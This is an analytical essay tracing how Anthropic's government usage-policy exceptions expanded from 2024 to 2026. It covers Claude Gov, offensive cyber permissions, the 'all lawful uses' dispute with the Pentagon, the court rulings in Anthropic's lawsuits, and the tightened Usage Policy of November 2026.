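The proposal to publish the exceptions was more modest. The critic who objected to "for example" suggested that Anthropic promise, on the exceptions page, to make every exception public. When Hubinger later asked readers what Anthropic should do differently, a commenter in the same collection of posts again called for a public list. An agency might refuse to be named, but Anthropic could still list the kinds of use it had allowed. Such a list would show whether foreign intelligence analysis was the only exception, though not whether the agencies stayed within the permitted uses.

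One commenter guessed that Anthropic's policy was too strict on weapons, since strengthening US security is good, although autonomous weapons might make it easier to stage a coup or lose control of AI. Another replied that nobody should read a usage policy as a commitment. The second commenter expected Anthropic to allow weapons development if it became profitable enough, and thought people could not then accuse the company of breaking a promise.

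The wording of the June announcement supports that reply. Anthropic wrote that its other restrictions "remain", which describes the present, and in the passage on the exceptions it used the word "commit" only about evaluating its partnerships. Anthropic would need an agency's agreement to loosen the rules in that agency's contract, but an agency has little reason to refuse more freedom, and the people the bans protect have no say.

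## What happened to the exceptions in 2025 and 2026

By early 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed much more than foreign intelligence analysis. Much of the public information about those terms comes from court records. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its remaining restrictions, and Anthropic refused to drop two of them. In March 2026, Anthropic sued over the government's response.

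### Claude Gov

In June 2024, Anthropic changed its contracts with agencies but did not mention changing the model. A year later, on June 6, 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced versions of Claude for agencies that work in classified environments, built using those agencies' feedback. These models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at interpreting intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and the languages that matter to national security work. Some agencies were already using them, including the Pentagon, which had started in March 2025 according to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), an early ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit.

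Claude Gov addressed the risk that the model would refuse work an agency's exception allowed, which a contract could not prevent. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had a similar problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial model refused some of its prompts. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

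Anthropic also described a wider range of uses than before. In June 2024, the only use it mentioned that involved military activity was warning of it. The uses it later suggested for Claude Gov included "strategic planning and operational support". In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, Anthropic wrote that Claude Gov was less likely to refuse requests about military operations.

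People who worried in 2024 about training AI for military work had little evidence that Anthropic was doing it. Claude Gov later provided some evidence. Still, training a model to read classified files is far from training it to kill, and Anthropic said Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models.

### The ASL-2 limit after Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had restricted the June 2024 exceptions to ASL-2 models "at present". In May 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. According to the news report *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, these protections make the model's safeguards harder to bypass and help prevent it from assisting with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ASL-2 condition had excluded none of Anthropic's models in 2024, but it would have kept Claude Opus 4, the company's new flagship, from the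 agencies.

Anthropic announced Claude Gov the following month without mentioning safety levels or naming the commercial models it was based on. The first versions were probably at ASL-2, since the Pentagon was using them two months before Opus 4 came out. Anthropic may have kept later versions at that level, or extended the exceptions to ASL-3 models without announcing it, as the words "at present" allowed. The second possibility seems more likely over time. In August 2026 the Northern District of California noted that the government was discussing the use of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, "in an array of sensitive contexts", and those talks would have been pointless if the exceptions still excluded every leading model.

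If Anthropic did extend the exceptions, it is unclear how it adapted the ASL-3 protections. Commercial versions of Claude have safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. The court found that Claude Gov's monitoring could not intervene, so any protection against misuse would have had to come from the model's training and access controls.

### The expansion of late 2025

Semafor reported in September 2025 that Anthropic was refusing domestic law enforcement uses of Claude. This fits the June 2024 terms, which covered only foreign intelligence. The refusal was Anthropic's choice, because the government clause would also have let it write an exception for a police agency.

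Anthropic was reportedly planning the opposite for defense and intelligence customers. In October 2025, Axios' *Scoop* described four planned changes to Anthropic's policies. The article relied on one unnamed source, and Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

- **Cyber operations.** Customers such as the Pentagon could use Claude Gov to conduct them "with a human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the decisions. Until then, the source said, Claude had only done work like analyzing cyber threats.
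- **Recommendations.** Claude could make recommendations about foreign intelligence as well as analyze it.
- **Military content.** Customers could have Claude simulate war games or write training materials for officers.
- **Sandboxes.** Anthropic would offer separate test environments in which customers could explore future uses, a practice it had previously restricted.

The third change was the smallest, because Anthropic had already suggested in June 2024 that agencies use Claude to write training scenarios. The second change could be minor or very large, because recommendations could range from translating more of a general's messages, which is close to analysis, to bombing the general's headquarters. Axios did not report which recommendations Anthropic would allow.

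The first change was the hardest to reconcile with the June announcement, in which Anthropic had kept its ban on "malicious cyber operations". The general policy's ban on hacking applied to states too, so an agency would have needed a new exception even if its lawyers argued that a lawful operation against a hostile state is not malicious.

Anthropic had made that exception by January 2026. The Northern District of California found that the policy then governing Pentagon work permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and "certain intelligence collection". If Axios' source was right about what Claude was doing in October, the permission for cyber operations was probably only a few months old. Collection was not among the four planned changes, and it goes beyond the June 2024 exceptions, which covered only analysis. The court did not specify what kinds of collection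 Anthropic allowed.

These permissions support an argument critics made in 2024 that the words "for example" on the exceptions page allowed for other exceptions. They do not show that agencies had any such permission when the Palantir deal began.

### The government addendum

In its complaint, Anthropic described a government-specific addendum to the Usage Policy. The addendum permits agencies to use Claude "to analyze lawfully collected foreign intelligence information", which Anthropic said it would not allow civilian users to do.

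The addendum also suggests that the exceptions had become more standardized. In 2024 Sellitto had described a case-by-case process, but the Northern District of California described the addendum as part of the terms for Claude Gov. The same court later found that the companies whose platforms supplied Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to the looser policy. This helps explain how the exceptions could work when an agency got Claude from a contractor like Palantir, a question the companies had not addressed in their November 2024 release.

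"Lawfully collected" is a broad category. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, for instance, lets the National Security Agency obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate warrant for each target. If the addendum's terms applied to the agency, it could presumably use Claude to analyze the whole collection, including messages to and from Americans. The wording is unclear on whether an analyst may search the collection for a particular American's name.

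Anthropic also wrote that the policy gives it no special ability to "control, oversee, or second-guess" the government's operations. It was answering the charge that it wanted a veto over the military, but this lack of control also raises the question of whether anyone could enforce the bans. The Northern District of California found that the limits on Pentagon work were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technologically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores. This confirms what critics argued in 2024, that Anthropic could not check for breaches.

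The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an appeals court ruling in a parallel case, emphasized a different kind of control, the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude through training. The majority noted that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two courts' accounts are compatible, because Anthropic could not monitor an agency or cut off its access to a forbidden use, but the restrictions it had trained into the model remained there after delivery.

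### Two limits in place of a longer list

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to set its Usage Policy aside and accept "all lawful uses". It later demanded the same for every deployment of Claude. Anthropic says it substantially agreed, except that it would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight.

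The result would have been much shorter than the list of remaining bans in the June announcement:

| Subject | June 2024 terms | Pentagon terms, January 2026 | Anthropic's offer in the "all lawful uses" talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence | Analysis allowed | Analysis and some collection allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Cyber operations | Malicious operations forbidden | Offensive operations allowed | Allowed if lawful |
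| Weapons | Design or use forbidden | Lethal autonomous warfare forbidden; other limits unclear | Lethal autonomous warfare forbidden |
| Surveillance at home | Domestic surveillance forbidden | Mass surveillance of Americans forbidden; other limits unclear | Mass surveillance of Americans forbidden |
| Disinformation and censorship | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed if lawful |

The last column shows an offer that the Pentagon rejected. It may slightly overstate what Anthropic offered, because the court's August order says that Anthropic agreed to remove "most" restrictions, so a few lesser ones could have remained.

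Even so, the offer would have allowed several uses that the June 2024 terms prohibited. An officer could have asked Claude which of two fuel depots to bomb first, as long as a human made the decision to strike. An agency with legal authority for covert action could have had Claude write posts under invented names. The analyst could have searched for the businessman in Ohio if the law allowed it, since a search for one person is not mass surveillance.

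Anthropic says in its complaint that its policy "has always prohibited" the two uses it refused to allow, mass surveillance and killing by autonomous weapons. The policy in force in June 2024 prohibited them only by implication. It mentioned neither, but its ban on tracking people without consent covered mass surveillance, and its ban on facilitating violence, on a fair reading, covered killing by an autonomous weapon. In negotiations in 2026, Anthropic gave up these broad rules but tried to keep the prohibitions on the two uses.

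Anthropic's reasons had also changed. In 2024 it had tied the exceptions to an agency's mission and legal authority. In 2026 it argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that a surveillance system might gather more about Americans than its user intended. It also argued, as in its statement on the Department of War, that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The reliability argument is less durable than the legal one, because a better model could meet it. Anthropic acknowledged this when it wrote that Claude could not do such work responsibly "at least at present".

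### Complaints that the terms were too strict or too secret

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, complained, without naming a company, that AI contracts from the Biden administration were too restrictive. In February 2026 he named Anthropic, telling the press that a company could not sell AI to the department and then not "let it do Department of War things".

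This complaint is consistent with the critics' fears of 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public rules but stricter than US law, so a civil liberties advocate could find them too permissive and a general could find them too restrictive. Michael's complaint is also evidence against the suspicion that the contractual bans were only for show, since officials would have had little reason to fight over terms they expected to ignore.

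The bans were unclear in practice. The D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether they barred using Claude in an overseas military operation already under way, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in February that the company had never objected to particular operations. Both accounts could be accurate if someone asked what the contract meant and the Pentagon took the question as an objection.

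One argument made on LessWrong in 2026 was that unpublished exceptions invite classified pressure, because an agency can demand more in secret and outsiders would see neither the demand nor the concession. The way the terms came to light gives this some support. Axios needed an unnamed source to report the planned expansion. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that The Intercept had to sue for the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic and three rivals, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted.

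The final confrontation fits the argument less well. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's ultimatum of February 2026 soon reached the press, and President Trump used a social media post to order agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic held to the two limits it had defended in public and was willing to give up most of the others. That is weak evidence for publishing exceptions, because Anthropic may have cared more about those two limits, but a company that has explained a limit to the public has more to lose if it drops it.

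In August 2026 the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, but in September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different statute. On October 13 Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

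### The Usage Policy of November 2026

While Anthropic was fighting to keep two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, it tightened the rules for everyone else. It published a new Usage Policy on October 8, 2026, which took effect on November 12. Anthropic wrote in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that most of the changes clarified existing rules, and that it had drawn on misuse it had seen in surveillance, weapons development and influence operations. State media outlets and government propaganda offices were among the users who had run fake accounts and news sites with Claude.

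The surveillance ban is much more detailed than in June 2024. It now covers monitoring a person's movements, online activities and associations, including "through analysis of previously collected data". An analyst who summarizes messages that others intercepted therefore cannot argue that this isn't tracking. Anthropic also forbids customers to build or improve tools for prohibited surveillance, so a contractor can break the rules without tracking anyone itself. The policy still lists battlefield management as an example of tracking people without consent.

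The weapons ban again covers operating weapons as well as making them. It extends to software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and to putting weapons on drones or other autonomous platforms. The general policy therefore directly addresses choosing strike targets, whereas in 2024 readers had to infer from the ban on facilitating violence whether that was allowed.

Covert counter-propaganda has also become harder to justify under the usage policy. Anthropic has removed the words "without consent or legal right" from the rule against fake personas, and a new section bans hiding who sponsors a message meant to influence public opinion, even if the message is true.

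The terms "mass surveillance" and "lethal autonomous warfare" do not appear in the new text, so the two limits that Anthropic defended in court still follow from broader bans. Anthropic left the government clause unchanged, so the company can still tailor any of these restrictions by contract, including the new one on targeting software.
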